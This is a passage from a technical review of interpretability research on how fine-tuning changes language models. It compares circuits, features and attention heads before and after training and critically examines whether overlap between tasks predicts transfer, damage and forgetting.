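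These percentages stand for five features out of 20 and four out of ten, because the method lists only ten features for each direction it selects. They also depend on the size of the dictionary. After training on tool use, the share of listed features with no apparent link to any assistant skill was 42.5% with a dictionary of 16,000 features and 12% with one of 262,000. Some of the apparent side effects may therefore come from small dictionaries that lump unrelated things together. If the code features are real, however, a forecast based on the topic of the training data would miss them.

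Image models similarly keep their features and change their strength. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), the original SAE left at most 25% of the variance unexplained after fine-tuning, and the tuned model gave more weight to features relevant to its task. But the training method penalised adding or removing features, so it was designed to produce this result.

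### Features that only seem new

If fine-tuning created many new features, a dictionary from the base model would miss them. Researchers have looked for such features with crosscoders, which give each feature a separate vector in each model. A feature whose vector has zero length in the base model appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these features are artefacts. The usual crosscoder has an L1 penalty that grows with the length of each direction. Suppose a feature fires at 1 and has a true strength of 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. For each model, training picks the length $c$ that minimises

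$$(s - c)^2 + \lambda c,$$

where $s$ is the true strength. The best choice is $c = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives 0.75 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The feature now looks as if fine-tuning created it, although the base model had it all along. A feature can also look new if the crosscoder represents the same concept in the base model with a different combination of features.

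Minder and colleagues tested for both errors in Gemma 2 2B by checking whether each supposedly new feature helped to explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the usual crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. Most of the features it assigned only to the chat model passed, and many were easy to interpret, including several that respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

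The L1 penalty that makes ordinary SAEs more reproducible also makes too many crosscoder features look new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires in different situations. The difference matters for forecasting because worked examples in a prompt might activate an old feature before fine-tuning, but a base model's dictionary has no entry for a feature that doesn't exist yet.

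## Comparisons of the model before and after fine-tuning

The modification claim is that fine-tuning on a task changes the same components that the base model uses for that task. The direct test is to find those components, fine-tune the model, and examine them again. The result depends on what counts as a change.

### Changes in weights, attention and importance

Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the word "dreadful" in a film review and writes a signal of twice that attention, which is 1. Later layers turn each unit of signal into one point for the answer "negative", so the head contributes 1 point. Training could then change any of several things:

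| What training changes | Head's own weights | Attention to "dreadful" | Points for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | same | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| An earlier layer, which makes the word easier to find | same | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| A later layer, which reads the signal twice as strongly | same | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The head's value matrix, in a direction that no later layer reads | changed | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The head becomes more important in the second and third rows although its weights stay the same, and in the last row its weights change without affecting its importance. The studies below mostly measured attention, activations or causal importance rather than weights, so they provide only indirect evidence about the modification claim.

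### The same heads after arithmetic training

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on) and must complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gets 66% of these right. Fine-tuning it on user conversations, which produced Vicuna-7B, hardly changes accuracy. Fine-tuning it on arithmetic raises accuracy to 82%, both with LoRA (Goat-7B) and with full fine-tuning (FLoat-7B).

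Path patching in Llama-7B gave a circuit of 72 heads, each counted at a particular token position. Some of the heads find the correct box's position in the list, others carry that position to the last token, and 40 "value fetchers" use it to look up the object. Prakash and colleagues then ran this circuit in the fine-tuned models, mean-ablating all other heads and leaving the MLP layers in place. They also found a new circuit of 175 heads in Goat-7B and ran it in all four models.

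| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

The original circuit's heads alone recovered 88 to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same sizes got at most 2% right. This is good evidence that the circuit survived fine-tuning.

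Goat's circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit, in the same roles, while random lists would share about four. The circuit looks largely preserved by containment, at 75%, but much less so by the Jaccard index, which is only 0.28 because Goat's circuit has many more heads.

Fine-tuning may have added fewer heads to the circuit than Prakash and colleagues conclude. The last column of the table shows that the longer list of heads also works in the base model, where it even outperforms the full model (perhaps because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer). Many of the "added" heads may therefore have been useful before fine-tuning. The researchers also started with 200 candidate heads for Goat and only 90 for Llama before removing the least useful ones, so part of the growth may come from that choice.

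To find out what had improved, they ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the value fetchers' outputs was enough to raise Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's. This does not show which weights changed, because a value fetcher's output could also improve if earlier layers supply better information about the box's position or the object, as in the second row of the first table.

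The study is also a clear case of transfer from one task to a very different one. But Prakash and colleagues did not look for an arithmetic circuit, so we don't know whether its overlap with the entity-tracking circuit would have predicted the improvement.

### The same heads after training on their own task

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the same task whose circuit they studied. They trained it for up to 100 passes through 6,360 IOI sentences, in which the model has to name the person mentioned only once. The table gives the correct name's average lead over the repeated name in the model's scores. The last column gives the difference between the leads that the newly found circuit and the original circuit produce in the same fine-tuned model.

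| Passes through the data | Lead in the full model | Difference between new and original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | |
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 0.41 |

New heads mattered most after three passes. By the end, the original heads alone produced almost the whole effect, so they must have become much stronger.

Chhabra and colleagues describe three ways this happened. Existing mover heads attended less to the repeated name. Some new heads began performing functions that other heads already performed. And some backup heads, which in the base model copy the name only when the usual mover heads are missing, became regular mover heads. The direct contribution of one of these to the lead rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Even the negative mover heads, which lower the right name's score, grew stronger.

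They also trained the base model on sentences that end with the wrong name, the repeated one. After five passes, the correct name's lead had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Mover heads now copied the repeated name, negative mover heads suppressed it, and the inhibition heads had lost most of their influence. The changes were again concentrated in the original circuit. The prompts were the same as in the correct version of the task, so activation overlap in the base model would have been at its maximum even though the training was very harmful. When they retrained the damaged model on correct sentences, the heads returned to their original functions.

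This is the best evidence here that training on a task changes the heads the task already uses. However, one of the main tests copied each head's attention pattern from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured only how the lead changed. It would not detect a head whose attention had shifted a great deal without affecting the choice of name. The result also doesn't show whether heads shared with a second task change more than the rest of the circuit, and there is no reason to expect that they would based on the gradient.

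### Connections that change more than components

GPT-2 already solves about 98% of IOI prompts without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies found so little restructuring, and chose arithmetic tasks that their base model, Pythia-1.4B, does badly on. Before fine-tuning, it correctly answered 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 and 15.7% of number sequences. With their largest standard LoRA adapter, accuracy rose to 80.5% and 92.7%.

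They extracted a circuit with EAP-IG at the start and at ten checkpoints during training. Their change rate is the average number of nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, as a percentage of the number in the first circuit. On the three tasks they highlight, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the circuit stabilized as accuracy rose. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning and in two larger models. The largest model, OPT-6.7B, showed the most change.

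Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises connections. But edges should change faster than nodes even if the changes are noise, because a node leaves the circuit only when all its edges do. If a head has three edges in the circuit and each has an independent 30% chance of dropping out, the head has only a 2.7% chance of dropping out. The researchers checked how stable their circuits are when they alter some of the test problems, but they did not subtract that variation from the change rate. Comparing the change rate with the difference between two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint on different problems would show how much of the change is due to training.

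An edge in these circuits also has no weights of its own. Its score is a difference in the source's output multiplied by the gradient at the destination, so training anywhere before or after the edge can move it into the top 5%. The "rewiring" is a change in causal importance, which could occur even if the weights at both ends stayed the same.

The disagreement with Prakash and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first seems. Both studies found that most of the old components stayed in the circuit, and Prakash and colleagues compared lists of heads without counting how many connections between the heads changed. The point about the model's starting ability still seems logically right to me, because a circuit for a task that the base model mostly fails may omit what a successful model needs. If so, overlap scores are least reliable for tasks the base model does badly, which are the ones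 people have most reason to fine-tune on.

### Attention heads that become more specific to a task

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, compared heads before and after full fine-tuning in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OPT-6.7B. Their "activation level" for a head is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Gamma^\top \frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial \Gamma},$$

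where $\Gamma$ is the head's attention weights on example $x_i$ and $L$ is the loss. Despite its name, this is an attribution score (attention times gradient), so the study measures causal importance.

Before fine-tuning, a few attention heads had most of the influence. Afterwards, influence was spread more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all heads have equal influence, fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT. Much of the shift came early in fine-tuning. The patterns for different tasks also became less alike, and the tasks separated into one group for mathematics and code and another for reasoning about text. An overlap score from the base model would therefore overstate how much these tasks have in common after fine-tuning.

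Zhao and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the change for a complex task from the changes for simpler ones. For mathematics problems that the model has to solve by writing code, a weighted sum of the changes for school mathematics and for code accounted for 97% of the variance across heads. Wang and colleagues found something similar with two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The circuit for these problems shared 470 of its top 1,000 edges with the combined circuits for the two steps, whereas the circuits for the steps shared 357 with each other. Both results support the relatedness claim, but the 97% may overstate how related the tasks are, because the changes for most tasks will resemble each other if fine-tuning on any task spreads influence over more heads in much the same way.

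Zhao and colleagues also tested transfer with real fine-tuning. They used mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark as targets and trained on questions from its other subjects. For training, they chose either the 500 questions whose attention-head patterns best matched the target's or 500 at random.

| Model | No training | 500 random questions | 500 matched questions |
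|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 30.0% | 34.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.1% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8% | 56.2% | 57.5% |

Matching did better than random selection in all three models, but random selection is a weak baseline. Simply choosing engineering and astronomy questions over law questions might have worked as well. The researchers also computed the patterns after fine-tuning on a small sample from the target subject, so the prediction did not come from the base model alone.

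### Layers that change and layers that matter

Li and colleagues compared the parts of a model that change during fine-tuning with the parts that are important for the task. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets: Yelp and SST-2 for sentiment, SQuAD and CoQA for question answering, and KDE4 and Tatoeba for English-to-French translation.

Edges were ranked by importance using edge attribution patching, and the top 400 were kept for each task. The method used pairs of prompts, the second of which hid the sentiment words, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence, depending on the task. Patching these 400 edges cut performance by 79 to 86%. Patching 400 random edges cut it by 44 to 67%, a surprisingly large drop. In Llama-2-7B, 400 edges are less than 0.1% of the total, so the test may be rather crude.

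For change, they compared each head's attention before and after training with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_j A^{\text{before}}_j \log \frac{A^{\text{before}}_j}{A^{\text{after}}_j},$$

which is zero if the head distributes its attention over the tokens $j$ exactly as before. They averaged this over token positions, texts and the heads in each layer.

Edge importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most did not necessarily have the most important edges. A second measure, which compares whole layers' representations before and after fine-tuning, showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of each model.

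This is only weak evidence against the modification claim. A layer's importance includes its MLP block, but the divergence covers only its attention heads. The residual stream is also a running sum, so changes from earlier layers accumulate, and the representations in late layers would differ most even if every layer's weights had changed equally. Finally, a comparison of whole layers cannot show whether the important heads within a layer changed more than the other heads.

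The divergence can also be misleading because it grows very large when a head stops attending to a token, whether or not the head's output matters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer averages were about 7 to 10. If a head shifted its attention to two tokens from 99.9% and 0.1% to 0.1% and 99.9%, the divergence would be only 6.9 with natural logarithms, so averages this high are hard to interpret as ordinary adjustments.

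It may be possible to locate some of the change from fine-tuning without looking at any task. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) looks for critical layers before fine-tuning, without task data, from how representations develop through the model. To the extent that fine-tuning has its effect in these layers, the location of change is a property of the model and cannot help distinguish one pair of tasks from another.

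### Overlap and damage between dissimilar tasks

Li and colleagues also tested the transfer claim. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset, measured its performance on datasets of the other two types, and compared the change with the overlap between the two tasks' top 400 edges. This gave 24 ordered pairs per model. Performance on the second task generally fell, and the paper reports that in all four models it fell further where overlap was higher. The reported correlation for GPT-2 small is 0.5.

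The paper's appendix lists the overlap and the size of the change for every pair. The correlations below come from those figures, with every change counted as a loss because the appendix doesn't show whether the changes for these pairs were gains or losses.

| Model | Range of overlap | Correlation with size of change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30.5–42.8% | −0.06 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 27.5–41.8% | 0.55 |
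| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.8–34.5% | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.5–46.8% | −0.28 |

Only the Qwen2 figure is clearly positive. A few unmarked gains among the losses could explain part of the discrepancy, but the published list does not support a positive correlation in every model. Llama-2-7B is the hardest to reconcile with one, because its overlaps vary most, so a real relationship should be easiest to see there. Training it on SQuAD changed Tatoeba performance by 88% at an overlap of 3.5%, but changed Yelp performance by only 2% at an overlap of 47%.

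The choice of training task explains far more in Llama-3.2-1B. Training on either sentiment dataset changed performance on the other types of task by 53 to 99%, while no other training changed it by more than 30%. A score of 1 for sentiment training and 0 for any other training correlates at 0.95 with the size of the change. This is plausibly because a model trained to answer with a single label stops writing translations and full answers.

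Overlap can hardly capture how training on one task can affect a second task more than the reverse, because overlap is nearly the same in both directions. Yelp and KDE4 had an overlap of about 26% whichever came first, but training on Yelp changed KDE4 performance by 83%, while training on KDE4 changed Yelp performance by only 6%.

The overlap was apparently not measured in the base model either. Li and colleagues say they looked for important components in the fine-tuned model, and their plots and robustness checks also use fine-tuned models. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between Yelp and SST-2 is 45.25% in one direction and 37.25% in the other, whereas two fixed lists of 400 edges from a single model would give the same percentage in both directions. Even a strong correlation would therefore have applied only to models that were already fine-tuned, and would not have shown that anyone could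 predict the damage beforehand.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests another source of damage that overlap would miss. It examines models that lost general ability after training on step-by-step reasoning, and finds that training repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed features found only in the base model. A suppressed feature doesn't count towards the overlap between two tasks if the training task never uses it. However, the finding relies on crosscoders, which can wrongly assign a shared feature to only one model.

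### Similar tasks that help each other

For two datasets of the same type, the effect usually had the opposite sign. Training on one improved performance on the other in 23 of 24 cases across the four models. The exception was Qwen2-0.5B, which got about 10% worse on KDE4 after training on Tatoeba. Yelp and SST-2, the restaurant and film reviews of the earlier examples, helped each other in every model:

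| Model | Gain on SST-2 from Yelp | Overlap | Gain on Yelp from SST-2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 47.0% | 45.3% | 29.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.2% | 39.8% | 8.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 23.5% | 33.5% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.5% | 16.8% | 89.2% | 8.0% |

The largest gains came with the lowest overlap, but this comparison is across models with different starting points, so it does not show that low overlap helps. The gains are relative to the base model's accuracy, and training on SST-2 raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 by 96.4%. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the base model must have started at 51% or lower, about chance for a choice between two labels. Much of what it learned from Yelp may have been simply to answer with one of the two labels.

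Overlap was somewhat higher on average for datasets of the same type (30 to 42%, depending on the model) than for datasets of different types (22 to 36%), which weakly supports the relatedness claim. In Llama-2-7B, however, Yelp had far more edges in common with SQuAD, a question-answering dataset (45 to 47%), than with SST-2, which is a sentiment dataset like Yelp (8 to 17%).

Similar overlaps thus accompanied improvement in one group of pairs and mostly damage in the other, as we would expect from the missing sign in the gradient formula.

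### Freezing what two tasks share

Correlations cannot show that the shared components cause the damage, so Li and colleagues also froze the components that two tasks share, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task, and tested the whole model on the second. They tried nine combinations of model and task pair, using Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. In all nine, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

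The paper interprets this as partial recovery of the lost performance, but some of the gains are too large for that. In Qwen2-0.5B, training on question answering had changed translation performance by 31 to 42%. If those changes were losses, the model kept at least 58% of its original performance, and an 84% improvement on that would put it above where it started, which protecting an old ability can't do. Either the percentages measure something else, such as the share of the loss that freezing recovered, or freezing allowed the training to improve translation.

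More importantly, Li and colleagues did not freeze an equally large random set of components for comparison. Freezing any large part of a model limits how far training can move it, which tends to protect old abilities and may also limit what the model learns. They do not report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. The frozen components could still behave differently after training, because training could change the earlier layers that feed into them.

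## Experiments that train or freeze chosen components

In these experiments, the researcher chooses which weights can change during training, instead of looking for changes afterwards. If learning happens in the components that a task already uses in the base model, training only those components should work much better than training a random set of the same size. The random set is essential to the comparison, but Li and colleagues did not include one when they froze the components that two tasks share.

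### Training a tenth of the neurons

Leng and Xiong reported an early positive result in July 2024, in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*. They scored every MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss. For each of six classification and six text-generation tasks, they then trained the top 10% of neurons and froze the rest of the model.

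| | Untrained | Random 10% | Task's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 53.3 | 54.8 | 83.2 |
| Generation (similarity to reference texts) | 19.8 | 22.5 | 37.0 |

A second model, Bloom-7b1, gave similar results. Training all of Llama-2-7B on a mixture of tasks reached 87.7 and 45.6, so a tenth of the neurons provided most of the possible improvement for classification.

Training random neurons worked surprisingly badly. A tenth of the MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B have over 400 million weights, about ten times as many as a rank-16 LoRA adapter on every matrix. Yet training a random tenth gave only 34.7% accuracy on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three possible answers, where guessing would give about 33%. The cause may be something other than the choice of neurons, such as an unsuitable learning rate.

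### Overlap and the number of trained neurons

Leng and Xiong also trained on three classification tasks and tested on three others. As they increased the share of neurons they trained from 10% to 50%, the Jaccard index between the training and test tasks' neurons rose from 20.8% to 84.5%, and accuracy on the test tasks rose from 80.7% to 83.1%. They conclude that greater overlap is associated with better generalisation.

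But overlap rose because pooling the lists of three tasks on each side selected more neurons, and larger sets overlap more by chance. If all six lists were random, pooling would raise the overlap index from about 16% to 78%. Accuracy could also have improved simply because more neurons were free to learn.

To separate the two explanations, they fixed the number of trained neurons and varied the share that belonged to the test tasks' set. As this share rose from 10% to 100%, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.2% with 10% of neurons trained, and from 81.8% to 83.6% with 50% trained. Overlap therefore seems to help by about two points. But the untrained model averaged 52.4% on these test tasks, so training 10% of neurons gained about 28 points even at the lowest overlap, compared with about 30 at the highest.

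This control experiment also raises a question about the first result. Only a tenth of the neurons in the control set belong to the test tasks, so the set should be close to random, yet it reached 80.2% after training on *other* tasks. Random neurons trained on those three test tasks themselves averaged only 54.3%. The two results are compatible if the rest of the control set came from the training tasks' own neurons, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it did. If the rest came from the whole model, random neurons can learn these tasks after all.

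Overlap also did not predict the direction of transfer. With 10% of neurons trained, the overlap was 12.9% from classification to generation and 11.8% from generation to classification. Training on generation raised accuracy on the classification tests to 78.4%, but training on classification barely changed performance on generation. Leng and Xiong suggest that a task with one-word answers doesn't teach a model to write longer texts.

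They then tried to prevent forgetting by training on several tasks in turn and updating only the neurons listed for the current task. After four tasks, average accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 47.1% when they updated all weights each time. This experiment had no random control either. A competing method reached 76.1% by keeping the LoRA updates for different tasks at right angles to each other, without identifying any task's neurons, so preventing forgetting may not depend on finding the right neurons.

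### Circuits that move during training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a negative result in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a target task together with a set of science questions, which represented the abilities the model should keep. They treated each weight matrix as a unit, with four per attention head and two per MLP block. For each target task, they found a circuit of 800 matrices in the base model, roughly a fifth of the total. They then trained either that circuit alone, 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP, or the whole model.

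On arithmetic, both restricted versions did better than training the whole model, but the circuit did no better than the random set. The result was similar across nine set sizes from 500 to 4,000 matrices, with average accuracy of 73.7% for circuits and 73.4% for random sets. The paper reports an advantage for circuits at 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, but training at those sizes covers nearly 80% of the model.

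It is unclear how much the model learned in this experiment. According to the paper, arithmetic accuracy never rose above its starting value, but one of its tables shows a 33-point improvement from full fine-tuning on the same pair of tasks. If the model learned little, a tie between the two sets would be weak evidence about where learning happens.

The paper's explanation is that the circuit changes during training, so freezing everything outside the old circuit also freezes parts the new one needs. To measure this change, the researchers added up the absolute changes in the causal effects of all edges. Attention edges changed more than MLP edges on most tasks. The circuits changed even when the target data contained only questions the base model already answered correctly, but they changed more on tasks it did badly. The change in attention edges averaged 0.97 on the paper's scale for three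 tasks the model had mastered and 1.64 for three it had not.

Some of this apparent movement may be noise. When the researchers extracted attention circuits from two samples of the same task's data, the rankings of edges correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 for the mastered tasks but only 0.45 to 0.53 for the unmastered ones. A ranking that depends this much on the sample would be a poor guide to which components to train, even if the underlying circuit stayed the same.

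In a further experiment, the researchers fully fine-tuned the model, found the circuit in the tuned model, and then trained only that circuit in the base model. This gave clearly better accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. The choice of components can therefore matter, but choosing them this way requires the full training run that the choice was supposed to guide.

### Forecasting the tuned model's important weights

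*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, August 2026), by three of the same researchers, presents a way to estimate the tuned model's list in advance. The method starts with a trial run that uses 1% of the training data and 1% of the normal learning rate. If $\theta$ is the base model's weights and $\theta'$ the weights after the trial, then $\Delta\theta = \theta' - \theta$ gives the direction in which training begins.

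Let $E(\theta)$ be a unit's attribution score in the base model. The method also needs the score's sensitivity, $S(\theta) = \nabla_\theta E(\theta)$, which measures how the score responds to changes in the model's weights. After the trial run, the score is approximately

$$E(\theta') \approx E(\theta) + \Delta\theta \cdot S(\theta).$$

The next step is to assume that full fine-tuning continues in the same direction but goes $K$ times as far. Because the sensitivity can change along the way, the method averages its values at the start and at the projected end:

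$$E(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) \approx E(\theta) + \frac{K}{2}\,\Delta\theta \cdot \big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big].$$

Since the right $K$ is unknown, the researchers average the forecast over ten values. They use the difference between the gradients in the trial model and the base model instead of second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

In an invented example, a unit has a score of 0.2, and the trial run raises it by 0.01. Near the projected end of training, a step of the same size would raise it by 0.03. With $K = 100$, the forecast is $0.2 + 50 \times (0.01 + 0.03) = 2.2$. A second unit has a score of 1, which training does not change. The second unit ranks higher in both the base model and the trial model, but the first ranks higher in the forecast.

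The forecast assumes that training follows a straight line, which is only roughly true. Because $S$ is the gradient of $E$, the total change in score along that line is exactly $E(\theta + K\Delta\theta) - E(\theta)$. Under the same assumption, a researcher could therefore more simply build the projected model and compute its attribution scores directly. The paper's main comparison does not include this option.

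### Results of the forecast

Chen and colleagues trained the top 20% of Mistral-7B's individual weights. They call this the "neuron level", although an MLP neuron has thousands of weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Weights trained | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3 | 94.0 | 15.7 |
| Random 20% | 88.3 | 95.0 | 43.8 |
| Top 20% in the base model | 87.5 | 95.5 | 55.8 |
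| Top 20% in the trial model | 92.8 | 96.1 | 87.2 |
| Top 20% in the forecast | 98.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |

The forecast did best in all three areas, and on arithmetic it beat selection from the base model by 43 points. (Another table in the paper gives the forecast's language score as 86.3, exactly ten points lower, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

The first row suggests that part of the effect has little to do with which weights are trained. The arithmetic questions have seven answer options, so guessing would get about 14% right. Full fine-tuning essentially failed, at 15.7%, while training a random fifth of the weights reached 43.8%. Under these training settings, updating fewer weights helped a great deal even when they were chosen at random. A better-tuned full run might have left much less for any selection method to improve.

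The trial model's result is also hard to explain. The full run makes three passes through the data, so the trial takes about 1/300 as many steps, each about 1/100 as large. By this rough estimate, the trial model's weights move 1/30,000 as far as in the full run. Attribution scores in the trial model and the base model should therefore be almost identical, yet selecting from the two models gave 87.2% and 55.8% on arithmetic. Repeating the selection with the same model on different samples would show how much of this gap is noise.

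In a second version, the researchers used LoRA on whole matrices and gave higher ranks to the more important ones. Most of the differences between methods then disappeared. Every method scored between 99.6% and 100% on logic and between 96.2% and 97.6% on language. On arithmetic, random ranks reached 76.4%, selection from the base model 83.5%, the trial model 99.6% and the forecast 100%. The forecast clearly beat the trial model only on harder problems, with up to seven digits or six steps.

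### Why the base model's list fails on missing skills

The forecast beat the base model's list by 0.8 points on language understanding, 11 on logic and 43 on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues explain these differences by how much the model has to change. If the base model can already do a task, attribution finds the parts that do it, and training mostly has to adjust them. If it can't, there may be no working mechanism to find, and the highest-scoring parts may be the ones that read the question format or produce an answer letter. The parts that will learn to add may still have scores near zero, which, as in the earlier star-rating example, doesn't rule out a large gradient.

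However, the base model's list beat random selection by 12 points on arithmetic, though it was slightly worse than random on logic and only slightly better on language. Leng and Xiong's results fit the explanation even less well, because their largest gains came on tasks that the untrained model could hardly do. Training only the selected neurons raised accuracy on MNLI from 35.3% to 82.5%.

This may be because their score uses the gradient of the loss on the correct answers, which is large when the model gets the answers wrong. The score may pick out neurons that training can adapt to the task, as well as those that already help with it. *Navigating by Old Maps* also finds that circuits shift less when the components to train are selected with gradient-based methods. This suggests that a list of components made to explain the base model's current answers may be less useful for predicting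 training than one based on the training loss, even if both come from the same model.

### Varying overlap and the amount of training separately

The experiments above changed which weights could learn. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training data, to vary overlap without varying the amount of training. Their paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why models forget facts when they learn new ones. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak, but stayed stable when they left out the new facts.

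Freezing parts of the model showed where this learning could happen:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the MLP layers was enough for the model to learn the new facts, and it caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. With the same settings, training only the attention layers taught the model almost none of the new facts.

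For the main test, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both conditions used the same question, possible answers and number of facts, and the model learned all the new facts in both. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new places had realistic names. With identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points for any number of new facts from a thousand to a million.

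The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Overlap here means the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal vectors for the new places and for real cities. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting rose with overlap:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
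| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Every condition in this experiment trained the same weights on the same number of facts, whereas in Leng and Xiong's main results overlap rose together with the number of trained neurons. Format, difficulty and answers also stayed constant, while correlations across pairs of tasks mix differences in these with overlap. The researchers measured similarity before any fine-tuning, so it could have served as a forecast.

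The result doesn't directly support counting shared neurons, because the measure compares whole internal vectors. It also concerns new facts of a single kind rather than different tasks. Still, Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a formula much like the earlier one for output weights. They treat the model as a memory that links a vector $k$ for each place to an output vector $u$ for each country. Learning new fact $j$, with answer $a_j$, changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by about

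$$\eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\big)\,(k_j \cdot k_h),$$

where $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The first bracket depends on the answers and can be positive or negative. The second is the overlap between the two places. Because the new places have random countries, their effects on an old fact push in many different directions and build up like noise. In this account, forgetting grows with the sum of the squared overlaps, $\sum_j (k_j \cdot k_h)^2$.

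The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it fails if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. A mean similarity of 0.45 implies a mean square of at least 0.20, so the sum of squares for a million identifiers would be at least about 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, the sum cannot exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore cause much more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. Much of the 0.45 may come from something that nearly all the model's vectors share and that does not cause interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and use it only to predict rankings.

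The amount of forgetting at a given level of overlap can also depend on the training method. In the 10,000-fact experiment, adding a penalty for departing from an earlier version's output probabilities cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, and the model still learned the new facts. High overlap with existing knowledge indicates a risk of forgetting under ordinary fine-tuning, but a different training objective can greatly reduce that risk.

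### Sufficient for learning, or where learning would occur

When training only a selected set of weights works well, that set is sufficient for learning the task, but ordinary fine-tuning may still make most of its changes elsewhere. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 2 on a task, each adds to the same score through one output weight, and the score has to rise by 1. Gradient descent on both output weights raises them by 0.2 and 0.4, so the second neuron supplies 80% of the increase. If the second neuron's weight is frozen, the first neuron can supply the whole increase, but its weight has to rise by 1, five times as much as in ordinary training.

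Conversely, training one set of neurons alone can fail even if ordinary fine-tuning makes most of its changes there. Fine-tuning might also depend on small changes elsewhere, such as in an earlier layer that has to supply better information.

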